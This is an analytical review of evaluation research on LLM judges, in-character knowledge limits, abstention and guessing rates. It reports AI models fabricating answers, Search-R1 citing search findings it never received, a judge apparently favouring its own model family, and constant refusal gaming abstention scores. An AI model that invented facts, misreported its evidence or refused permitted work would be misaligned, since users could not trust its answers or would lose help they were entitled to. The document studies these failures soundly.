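Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against reference labels rather than against each other. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a real model's reply and one criterion, and the judge has to decide whether the reply meets that criterion.

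Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked for earlier tests. Four models first graded each reply against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the disputed criteria one at a time. If they now agreed on a criterion, it went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two other models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments and gave their own verdicts. The researchers put the criterion in the hard set if those two agreed and discarded it if they didn't.

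Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on replies that meet the criterion and its accuracy on replies that don't. Guessing or always saying yes gives 50%. Pan and colleagues ran only some of the judges on both sets.

| Judge | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
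| o3 | Not tested | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the hard items. It scored 49.5% on the ones whose instructions came from a system prompt, where developers often put role profiles.

These figures understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because even the easy set contains only criteria that initially caused disagreement. On a separate set of 506 disputed, human-labelled items, the four models' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well do better.

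The labels are imperfect too. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85%, so a judge that always matched those people would score only about 85%. And o3 had an advantage because it had helped choose the label for every hard item. Yet its verdicts differed from many of those labels when it graded the items without seeing the other models' arguments. This suggests that its verdicts on close cases aren't very stable.

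Pan and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy across types of criteria. Three of the four judges were less accurate than usual on whether a reply kept to a role or persona. Qwen3-235B, for example, got 71.1% of these criteria right, compared with 77.5% of all criteria. GPT-4o was the exception, with 72.0% on these and 71.2% overall, because it was weak on nearly every type. It did worst, at 61.3%, on whether things came in the required order, which a program could often check instead.

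The judge's accuracy also depended on how it graded. GPT-4.1 was 63.4% accurate when it graded a whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons. Giving reasons first raised this to 70.4%, grading one criterion at a time raised it to 75.5%, and doing both raised it to 82.2%. RoleMRC's prompts already cover one question at a time, the change that helped more. A short explanation before the 1 or 0 would be easy to add.

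In a further test, three judges graded the same replies from a small Qwen model. Using the quick method, GPT-4o gave the model 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. When the judges gave reasons and graded each criterion separately, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Why rankings can survive a change of judge

Suppose a judge passes a share s of the good replies and wrongly passes a share f of the bad ones. If a model's real pass rate is p, its score will be

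score = p × s + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (s − f)

If s and f are the same for every model, the judge's errors shift the scores and shrink the gaps between them, but don't change their order. Each measured gap equals the real gap times s − f, which is 2B − 1, where B is balanced accuracy. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is 84.4% on easy items, so a real gap of 30 points between two models would appear as about 21. On hard items it is 56.0%, so the same gap would appear as less than 4, and a test would need thousands of items to detect it reliably.

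Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same saved replies from 14 models on ComplexIF's open-ended tasks. Each model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Yet the judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between every pair of judges, where 1 would mean the same order.

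| Model graded | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (%) | GPT-5.5 as judge (%) | GPT-OSS 120B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6 | 51.3 | 57.4 |

Judges whose scores correlate highly over 14 models can still disagree about which of two models a developer should choose. With Opus as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with either of the other judges, Gemini scores higher.

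Judging by the table, s and f may also not be quite the same for every model. Xu and colleagues checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own replies and found no clear sign of this, because it scored other weak models just as generously. The same calculation is less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored its own replies 8.3 points above the average of the other two judges and Sonnet 4.6's replies 8.0 points above. Those are the largest differences among the 14 models, followed by 6.6 points for Sonnet 4.5. The differences for the two Gemini models were about 5 points. Favouritism towards Claude's style would explain this, but Opus also wrote the tasks and their criteria, so Claude models may simply interpret the criteria as Opus meant them.

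Individual verdicts were much less consistent than the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 94.5% of the criteria they judged, which sounds excellent until one allows for chance. About 90% of criteria pass whoever is judging, so two judges who paid no attention to the replies would still agree on about 85%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.945 − 0.848) / (1 − 0.848) ≈ 0.64

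A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The other two pairs of judges scored 0.57 and 0.53. Many of the disagreements cancel out over thousands of criteria, but they don't when a developer reads one failed reply or when a test has 42 items.

Each judge in ComplexIF graded all of a task's open-ended criteria together, which Pan and colleagues' tests found less accurate than grading each one separately. Separate grading might narrow the gap of 5 to 9 points, but it would require several times as many calls to the judge. Programs checked about a fifth of the criteria, and those results didn't depend on which model was the judge.

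Researchers who need the real pass rate as well as a ranking can estimate s and f by having people grade a few hundred of the replies, then reverse the formula:

p = (score − f) / (s − f)

If a judge passes 90% of good replies and 25% of bad ones, a score of 80% means that about 85% of replies are actually good, and a score of 50% means that about 38% are. The sample should include enough bad replies to measure f, and enough replies from each model to check whether the judge's error rates are similar across models. For role-play, it should also include many borderline refusals, because careful people may disagree about whether Evan declined.

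## The balance between declining and being useful

A test of Evan Brightcode needs both questions outside his field and questions he should answer. Without the second kind, a model could get full marks by replying "Sorry, not my area" to everything, and without the first, a model that never declined would look just as good. Zhang guarded against rewarding constant refusal by reporting permitted use alongside the leaks. *Staying In Character* instead combines both abilities into one score, which makes systems easy to rank but can hide why one did badly.

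### A score that falls to zero at both extremes

The KBF-QA test (KBF stands for knowledge boundary fidelity) has two questions for Dr Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. One asks where his patient went on the night he escaped. Seward found the patient in the grounds of a deserted house, so he should answer. The other asks whom his friend Lucy imitated in private. Lucy wrote in her diary that she would imitate Mina Harker, but nothing suggests that Seward knows this at that point in the story, so he should decline.

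Of the 4,386 questions, 2,442 should be answered and 1,944 should be declined. A model that always declined would be right 44% of the time, and one that knew all eight novels by heart and never declined would be right 56% of the time, but neither would be useful for playing Seward.

The KBF score prevents this with a weighted harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of two accuracies. Let R be the share of answerable questions that a system answers correctly, and D the share of off-limits questions that it declines. Weighting each by its share of the questions gives

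1/KBF = (2,442/4,386)/R + (1,944/4,386)/D

and therefore

KBF = 4,386 / (2,442/R + 1,944/D)

As D approaches zero, 1,944/D grows without limit and pulls the score down to zero, however good R is. The same happens when R approaches zero. For naive retrieval, which searches the whole book for passages similar to the question, the sum is

4,386 / (2,442/0.638 + 1,944/0.100) = 4,386 / (3,828 + 19,440) ≈ 0.189

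The table compares the published scores with plain accuracy, the share of all questions a system got right. ReverieMem is the researchers' own system, and BookWorld is an earlier one for building characters from novels. All the systems used the same model, gpt-5-mini.

| System | Answered correctly, R (%) | Declined correctly, D (%) | Plain accuracy (%) | KBF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 18.9 |
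| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem without its fact store | 10.8 | 93.1 | 47.3 | 17.8 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

The version without a fact store, which declines nearly everything, ranks second by plain accuracy but last by KBF. The paper prints the KBF formula with D in both denominators, which would reduce the score to D and give this version 93.1. That must be a misprint, because the published scores fit only with R in the first denominator.

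The harmonic mean rises mostly when the weaker ability improves. If naive retrieval declined one more percentage point of the off-limits questions, its score would rise by about 1.5 points, but one more point of correct answers would add only 0.05. This incentive is sensible, but it makes the score unreliable for small differences between unbalanced systems. Naive retrieval scores higher than the version without a fact store (18.9 to 17.8) only because KBF-QA has more answerable questions. With equal weights, naive retrieval would score lower (17.3 to 19.4).

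A middling score can also come from luck. A model that could answer every question but couldn't tell what each character knew might decline 47% of the questions at random. It would get 53% of the answerable questions right and correctly decline 47% of the others, for a KBF of 50%. Choosing at random among the five options would score 20%, which is more than naive retrieval scored. So a score above 50% shows that a system can tell the two kinds of question apart at least a little, while a lower score doesn't show whether it can.

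The published figures don't show how often each system declined an answerable question. ReverieMem failed 32% of those questions, and each failure could be a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal. A developer would want to know which, because inventing a destination for Seward's patient misleads the reader, whereas having Seward claim he has forgotten it only makes the conversation dull. The researchers presumably have the refusal counts already, since a program matched each reply to one of the five options.

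### Who can know each fact

ReverieMem stores three things about a character: first-person summaries of the scenes they were in, facts from the novel, and examples of how they speak and behave in different moods. The facts matter most for KBF-QA. There are 12,468 across 50 characters, and each fact comes with a list of the characters who can know it.

In *A Study in Scarlet*, for instance, Drebber goes to Euston Station. The list for that fact contains Stangerson, who travelled with him, and Jefferson Hope, who followed them both onto the platform. A character can also be listed as a member of an organisation. Members of the Reform Club can know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there, because it is on display. Some facts are common knowledge in the setting, such as the long summer evenings in *Tom Sawyer*. A language model drafted the lists, and the researchers checked them against the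 scenes.

When a user asks Seward something, the system finds the relevant scenes in his memories. It then writes a more specific question about the missing detail and searches only the facts whose lists include him. It repeats this until it has enough to reply or reaches a fixed number of rounds. If nothing supports an answer, it is instructed to say so in Seward's voice. Replies took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds with only a profile.

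The researchers removed or altered parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | R (%) | D (%) | KBF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| No scene memories | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| No fact store | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Same facts, open to every character | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, random lists | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Giving every character access to every fact lowered D by 31 points, as expected. It also lowered R by 13 points, perhaps because facts from other characters' lives displaced the relevant ones in the search results. With random lists, the system still declined 77% of the off-limits questions but lost more than half of its correct answers. Much of its declining therefore seems to come from finding nothing relevant, and the accurate lists help mainly by letting the character answer the questions it should.

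These results are weaker evidence that ReverieMem can work out what a character knows. The same kind of list determines which questions Seward should decline and which facts the system is allowed to retrieve. When a question is off limits, the system's filter has already removed the relevant fact, while naive retrieval can search the whole book. The comparison shows that correct lists are valuable, but not how well the system would do if different people made its lists and the answer key. Independent readers could test this by relabelling a few hundred questions without seeing the lists. The researchers name independent relabelling as future work.

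Even with this advantage, the system answered 19% of the off-limits questions. Some answers were probably guesses, and others may have come from gpt-5-mini's training, since most of the novels are famous.

### How often the limit comes up

The character should decline 44% of the questions in KBF-QA, but the share could be far smaller in an ordinary conversation. Most people who talk to Dr Seward will ask about his patients or his friends, and few will ask what's in a diary he hasn't read.

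This affects which version of ReverieMem a developer should prefer. Without scene memories, the system gained 11.5 points on answerable questions and lost 34.2 points on off-limits ones. If x is the share of off-limits questions in real use, the two versions give equally many right replies when

(1 − x) × 11.5 = x × 34.2

This gives x = 25%. If fewer than a quarter of the questions are off limits, the version with the lower KBF would give more correct replies. A developer who considers a leak three times as bad as a missed answer would multiply the right-hand side by three, which would lower the break-even point to 10%.

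The right balance therefore depends on the product. In a murder mystery, players will constantly ask characters about things the characters don't know, and one leak can ruin the game. In a private chat with a fictional friend, hardly any question is off limits, and a character who keeps claiming not to know would soon become tiresome. Combining the two errors into a single score requires deciding how much each one counts, so test-makers should publish R and D alongside that score, as these researchers did.

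### Why models guess

A user may also ask Evan a question in his own field that the model can't answer, such as the release date of a minor web tool. His role gives him no reason to decline, but the model still shouldn't make up a date.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

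Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > k / (1 + k)

If t is the level of confidence at which answering should start to pay, then t = k/(1 + k), and so k = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

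They also want the question to state the threshold, for example "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident". This seems fair, because the right level of caution depends on the use, and a model has no basis for choosing that level unless it is told how much a wrong date matters to the test-maker. With a stated threshold, the same model could do well at every level.

### Confidence in the answer and in the character

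This threshold doesn't work for the platelet question. The model may be 99% sure which foods are relevant, so it would answer even with a penalty of 9. But Evan should decline, and more firmly the better the model knows the subject, because a correct medical lecture is more out of character than a muddled one.

A test of role-play needs a second probability, q, that the character could know the answer. Suppose that answering a question beyond the character's knowledge costs L points, whether or not the answer is right. The model should then answer when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

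q × [p − (1 − p) × k] > (1 − q) × L

For the platelet question, q might be 0.02, and the model should decline unless the penalty for a leak is almost zero. When Evan gets a question about web development, q is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the rule is almost the same as Kalai and colleagues' threshold.

The formula is most useful for questions in between, such as how to set up a database for a small website. Suppose the model estimates a 95% chance that its answer is right and a 70% chance that Evan would know it, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The left-hand side is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the penalty for a leak is also 1, the right-hand side is 0.3 and Evan should answer. If the penalty for a leak is 3, the right-hand side is 0.9 and he should decline. Two developers could reasonably want different replies from the same character, and RoleMRC avoids this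 disagreement only by leaving such questions out.

But better estimates of q wouldn't be enough. In *CHARM*, models playing Shakespeare usually denied knowing Beth Harmon and then answered a question about her anyway. A scoring penalty can change this only if developers train the model with that penalty, or if the model can act on a warning in the prompt.

### Recognising an unanswerable question

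Ordinary assistants have shown a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some contain a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail. In one example, a user whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

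The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in an existing problem. A good model should abstain because the numbers it needs are missing. Reasoning models were worse at this than the ordinary models they were built from. In two such comparisons, further training in reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% across the datasets. The models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

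The models' written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones. When the reasoning limit for one model, s1, rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it became more accurate on answerable problems but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain did help, without causing many unnecessary refusals.

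The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked far less with high reasoning effort, so reasoning may not always make models more reckless. The judge was also a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that always declined would score 100%. They also calculated precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and combined the two in an F1 score. F1 is also a harmonic mean, but it penalizes constant refusal less. On KBF-QA's mix of questions, a model that declined everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 44%, giving it an F1 of 61% but a KBF score of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so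 constant refusal doesn't explain their results, but F1 could badly mislead anyone who used it to tune a cautious character.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to measure this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score ranges from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

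The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. By the definition in *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals and other replies that aren't correct)

It measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, so "guessing rate" would be a clearer name. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In October, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

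The 59% doesn't mean that most of Astra's answers are false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers on this test. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 20% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first is wrong on 24% of all questions and the second on 3%. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the first scores 36 and the second 17. A user might reasonably choose the first for its higher score or the second because it makes fewer errors.

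Judging models by a low rate alone can also reward constant refusal. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in the results Artificial Analysis listed around September 2026. A model that small can presumably answer few of the questions correctly, so it probably achieved that rate by declining most of them. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable was wrong on about 24% of the questions and guessed on nearly three-quarters of those it couldn't answer.

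A model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

For role-play, these rates are relevant to questions the character should be able to answer but the model can't. A model that often guesses is more likely to have Evan invent the release date of a web tool. The rates are weak evidence of whether it would also have him explain platelets. Gemini 4 Argon could have learned to decline when it is unsure and still answer confidently, in character, whenever it knows the facts.

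### When a search finds nothing

Many assistants search for information before they answer, which adds another way to miss that a question is unanswerable. A search tool normally returns its best few passages even if none is useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens if the tool instead reports that it found nothing useful.

One study took 557 questions that Wikipedia could answer and ran each one twice, once with a complete index of 21 million passages and once after deleting every passage that contained the answer. This is a neater design than RoleMRC's, which uses different questions for its "answer" and "no answer" items. Because the question is the same both times, its subject can't reveal whether the model should decline.

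In the main comparison, the tool returned either its usual irrelevant passages or a message saying it had found no reliable results and the index might not contain the information. The table gives results for the 257 questions from one of the two datasets, with the answers deleted. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

| Model | Usual passages: declined (%) | Usual passages: wrong (%) | Usual passages: right from memory (%) | Failure message: declined (%) | Failure message: wrong (%) | Failure message: right from memory (%) |
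|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 79.0 | 4.3 | 90.7 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 69.6 | 5.8 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 37.4 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1.6 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 2.7 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

The message worked extremely well on the two Qwen models and hardly at all on the two newest Claude models, which answered from memory. Search-R1's developers trained it to search and rewarded only correct answers, and it almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong runs after a failure message, its reasoning cited a finding it had never received. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because Search-R1's training never rewarded answering "unknown".

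Whether Opus was wrong to answer depends on the penalty for errors. After the failure message, it gave as many right answers as wrong ones, so its answers were worth as much as declining with a penalty of 1, and much less with a penalty of 3. Qwen3-8B, with the usual passages, gave 18 wrong answers for every right one, so declining would have been better with almost any penalty. The wrong-answer figures are upper limits, because the researchers scored replies by matching text and counted some hedged replies as wrong.

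Whether a character should answer from memory depends on its role. If Evan is a general companion, he should answer a question about React from memory when the search fails. If he works on a company's help desk and the operator wants only documented answers, any answer from memory breaks the rule, even a correct one. For Sonnet and Opus, a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better than the tool's message, but it raised their average rate of declining only to 17%.

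The wording of the message strongly affected how often Haiku declined. It declined 70% of these questions, up from 34%, when the message also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown". A vague warning that confidence was low, placed above the usual passages, had almost no effect. Chandradevan and colleagues suggest that the model focuses on whatever passages it is given, which also fairly describes how Zhang's characters repeated speech they couldn't hear.

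These results assume a tool that always detects its own failures, but real detectors miss some failures and block some useful answers. The most sensitive one tested, a language model that checked whether the passages supported an answer, caught 61% of the unanswerable questions in this dataset but also rejected 28% of the answerable ones. If 100 out of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, it would catch 61 of those and block 252 of the 900 answerable ones. Some of the blocked questions would have received wrong answers anyway, but few operators would accept that trade-off unless wrong answers were very harmful. Detectors limited to false alarms on about 5% of answerable questions caught only 16% to 26% of the unanswerable ones.

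### When an attempt helps and when it spoils the story

A character who admits the limits of their knowledge but still attempts an answer seems to avoid the choice between declining and being useful. This works best when the character could plausibly have the information in hand. For example, if the user gives Evan, a web developer, an article about platelets, he could say, "I build websites, so check this with a doctor, but the page you sent mentions papaya." This helps the user, and Evan stays in character without pretending to be an expert.

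Disclaiming knowledge and then guessing fails when the information could have come only from the model. If Seward says, "I cannot possibly know, but I believe it was Mina Harker," the player still learns what was in the diary, and the disclaimer makes matters worse by drawing attention to the impossible knowledge. Similarly, a simulated pupil who says "I can't do subtraction, but is it 27?" spoils the teacher's exercise as much as one who gives the answer outright.

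So a developer could allow attempts based on what the character can see, has heard or could work out, and forbid all others. In a game that already records what each character perceives, software could supply the permitted information. For an invented character like Evan, the model would have to judge what is permitted, and it would allow some attempts that it should forbid.

A refusal can also be useful if it suggests someone else to ask. "You would have to ask Lucy" keeps Seward within his knowledge, reveals nothing about the diary, and gives the player something to do next. It is also a better line than "I don't know", but both would get the same mark on KBF-QA, because its five options include only one refusal. Evan's suggestion to try a doctor is useful in the same way, and it matters more if the user is asking about their own blood test. In that case the user's health is more important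 than the role, and the model should give the advice plainly even if that means dropping the character.

### Scoring the middle course

Tests with only two outcomes have to put an attempt on one side or the other, and they don't agree on which.

| Test | Likely treatment of an attempt |
|---|---|
| KBF-QA | An answer, if the matching program picks the option it names |
| AbstentionBench | A refusal, because caveats and partial answers count as abstaining |
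| Search-agent study | Right if it contains the expected answer, otherwise usually wrong |
| RoleMRC | Counts towards style but not towards the knowledge boundary |

Kalai and colleagues accept that even right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since people also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. Giving an attempt its own score would be a practical improvement. Suppose that, on a question the character is allowed to answer, the scoring is as follows:

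- A plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong.
- An attempt earns 0.8 if right and loses 1 if wrong, because the user has had a warning.
- Declining earns 0.

An attempt beats declining when 0.8p > 1 − p, or above 56% confidence. A plain answer beats an attempt when p − 3(1 − p) > 0.8p − (1 − p), or above 91% confidence. The model should therefore decline below the first threshold, hedge between the two and speak plainly above the second. If a correct attempt earned a full point instead of 0.8, hedging would always be at least as good as a plain answer, and Evan would end up hedging every statement about his own job.

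These numbers suit questions the character may answer. When the character couldn't know the answer, revealing it does as much harm with a warning as without one, so both replies should lose the same number of points. An attempt that reveals nothing, such as a guess based on what Seward has seen of Lucy's friends, could earn as much as a refusal. A judge would then need to record whether each reply admitted the limit and whether it used information the character couldn't have. Seward's line about Mina Harker would pass the first check and fail the second, which is more useful to the developer than a single zero.

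## What training on these tests changes

Training a model on a test's questions usually raises its score on that test. The model may have learned to respect a character's limits, or only to recognise the test's phrases. Researchers can tell which by testing it on questions from another source, but few have done so.

### RoleMRC's trained models

Lu and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chat assistants. They mixed RoleMRC with other data to train the models on more than its few formats. The SFT stage used 80,000 examples: 24,000 from RoleMRC, 16,000 from an older role-playing dataset called RoleBench, and 40,000 general instructions. The DPO stage used 28,000 pairs, half of them from RoleMRC.

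The table gives the LLM judge's scores in percent. Meta and Alibaba trained the Instruct versions from the same base models for general use.

| Part of the test | Llama Instruct | Llama SFT | Llama DPO | Qwen Instruct | Qwen DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 68.2 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 63.7 | 72.8 |
| Role style | 84.5 | 67.3 | 97.0 | 60.0 | 96.5 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 48.8 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 54.3 | 86.8 |
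| Nested instructions | 44.3 | 52.5 | 79.1 | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| Prioritised instructions | 9.5 | 73.8 | 83.3 | 7.1 | 90.5 |

The paper has no scores for the untrained base models on this test, so the table compares two training methods rather than a model before and after training.

The trained Llama did far better than Llama Instruct on all three kinds of added rule. On topic bans, it probably passed 35 of 42 items, compared with 4 for Llama Instruct, a difference far too large to be chance, even in so small a test. Its lead on the knowledge boundary was only 6.5 points, give or take five. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model with no RoleMRC training, scored 76.3% there, slightly more than either trained model.

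### Why the rules came more easily

Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Each of the 15 topic bans appears about 160 times in the SFT data, always followed by a refusal. Each format rule appears about 80 times, and each claim of limitless knowledge about 200 times. The DPO pairs then repeat them.

Lu and colleagues built the test items in the same way as the training items and list only one set of rules, so the test very probably uses the same sentences. A model could get full marks on topic bans by learning 15 sentences that mean "refuse". They warn that their system prompts are rather similar, which may limit how well the training carries over. They could have measured this by keeping five of the bans out of the training data and testing on those.

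A model can't learn knowledge limits by memorising a list like that, because there are about 10,200 profiles and it has to infer from each one what the character would know. It then has to withhold facts it learned in training that the character wouldn't know. Zhang found that many models failed to do this even when they could state the limit correctly.

Still, RoleMRC's off-limits questions are so far from the character's field that they should have been easy for a trained model. The labels may be part of the problem. The SFT data contains 2,000 refusals and 2,000 attempts, and unless something in the prompt distinguishes the two, a model can only learn to refuse about half the time.

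Suppose the test has 300 questions that the character should answer and 300 that it should refuse. A model that got all of the first kind right and half of the second would score 75%. The two DPO models scored 74.7% and 72.8%. This could be a coincidence, since the judge had no answer key and must have made some mistakes, but separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether it is. If the labels are the cause, more training on the same data won't help. The prompt for the attempts would need a sentence that asks for a refusal.

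The DPO pairs may have widened the gap between following format rules and declining off-limits questions. Both replies in an off-limits pair decline, but in a format-rule pair the worse reply presumably lacks the required emoji or tag, so training on the pair directly rewards following the rule. DPO raised Llama's nested-instruction score by 27 points and its knowledge score by 7.

### The same models on other tests

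IFEval, a test of 541 instructions that a program can check, gives the clearest sign that the rule-following didn't transfer. The Llama DPO model beat Llama Instruct by 79.1% to 44.3% on RoleMRC's format rules but lost by 46.6% to 57.7% on IFEval. Qwen shows the same reversal, with 79.8% to 26.6% on RoleMRC and 48.0% to 65.7% on IFEval. A general improvement should have appeared on both tests, though the trained models may still be better at following rules while in role, because IFEval has no characters.

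Lu and colleagues also report gains on RoleBench, but RoleBench was in the training mix. They also tested on the interviews from *Character-LLM*, which are a better check because they were not in the mix. On single questions, the trained Llama and Llama Instruct both averaged 6.52 on a seven-point scale. In longer interviews, the trained model scored slightly lower, 5.99 against 6.05. Qwen improved on single questions, from 6.25 to 6.53.

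*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence on limits. It evaluated both RoleMRC models on CharacterBench, a bilingual test with nearly 4,000 characters. On boundary consistency, which measures whether a character stays within its limits of knowledge and behaviour, the RoleMRC versions of Llama and Qwen scored 3.72 and 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which is less than half their size and had no special role-play training, scored 3.89. Some of the shortfall may be due to language, since RoleMRC is in English. The two models were better than GPT-4o at remembering earlier turns, scoring about 4.17 compared with 3.79.

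### The cost to general ability

The next table gives percentages for the Llama models on five general tests, with an average over all nine that Lu and colleagues used.

| Test | Base | Instruct | RoleMRC SFT | RoleMRC DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.0 | 77.4 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.8 | 34.1 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 16.7 | 57.7 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
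| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.3 | 68.1 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 35.2 | 40.8 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Average of nine tests | 38.1 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 43.3 |

Lu and colleagues compare each model with the one it was trained from, and conclude from this that their models lost no general ability. SFT raised Llama's score by 4.1 points over the base model and DPO added another 1.2, but Meta's training raised the same base model's score by 11.8 points.

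Even compared with the base model, the DPO model scored three to four points lower on general knowledge and competition mathematics, which its higher average obscures. A 30-point rise on IFEval accounts for well over half of its total gain. Qwen's average fell by 0.3 points after SFT.

The base model is the right comparison for measuring what the training made the model forget, because it lacks the skills that Meta later taught the Instruct version. But a studio choosing a model for its game would compare RoleMRC's version with the Instruct version, and RoleMRC's is 19 points worse at school mathematics and 11 points worse on IFEval. Starting from the Instruct version might have avoided much of this. Humanish, a role-playing model that another developer trained from Llama Instruct, averaged 50.6 on the same nine tests, though it scored only 4.8% on RoleMRC's topic bans.

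### Adjusting a few neurons

DPO also slightly lowered the multi-turn scores, from 91.5% to 90.5% for Llama and from 91.0% to 86.8% for Qwen. Lu and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that later training weakens something the model learned earlier. They looked for the cause in Llama, where the drop was four replies out of 400.

The researchers ran the test questions through the SFT and DPO models and counted how often each neuron was among the most active 20%. The counts hardly changed in layers 3 to 11 but changed more in layers 12 to 31. The researchers then multiplied the output of the most changed neurons by 0.999999, with no further training.

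| Part of the test | Before (%) | After (%) | Likely change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 74.67 | 77.33 | +16 of 600 |
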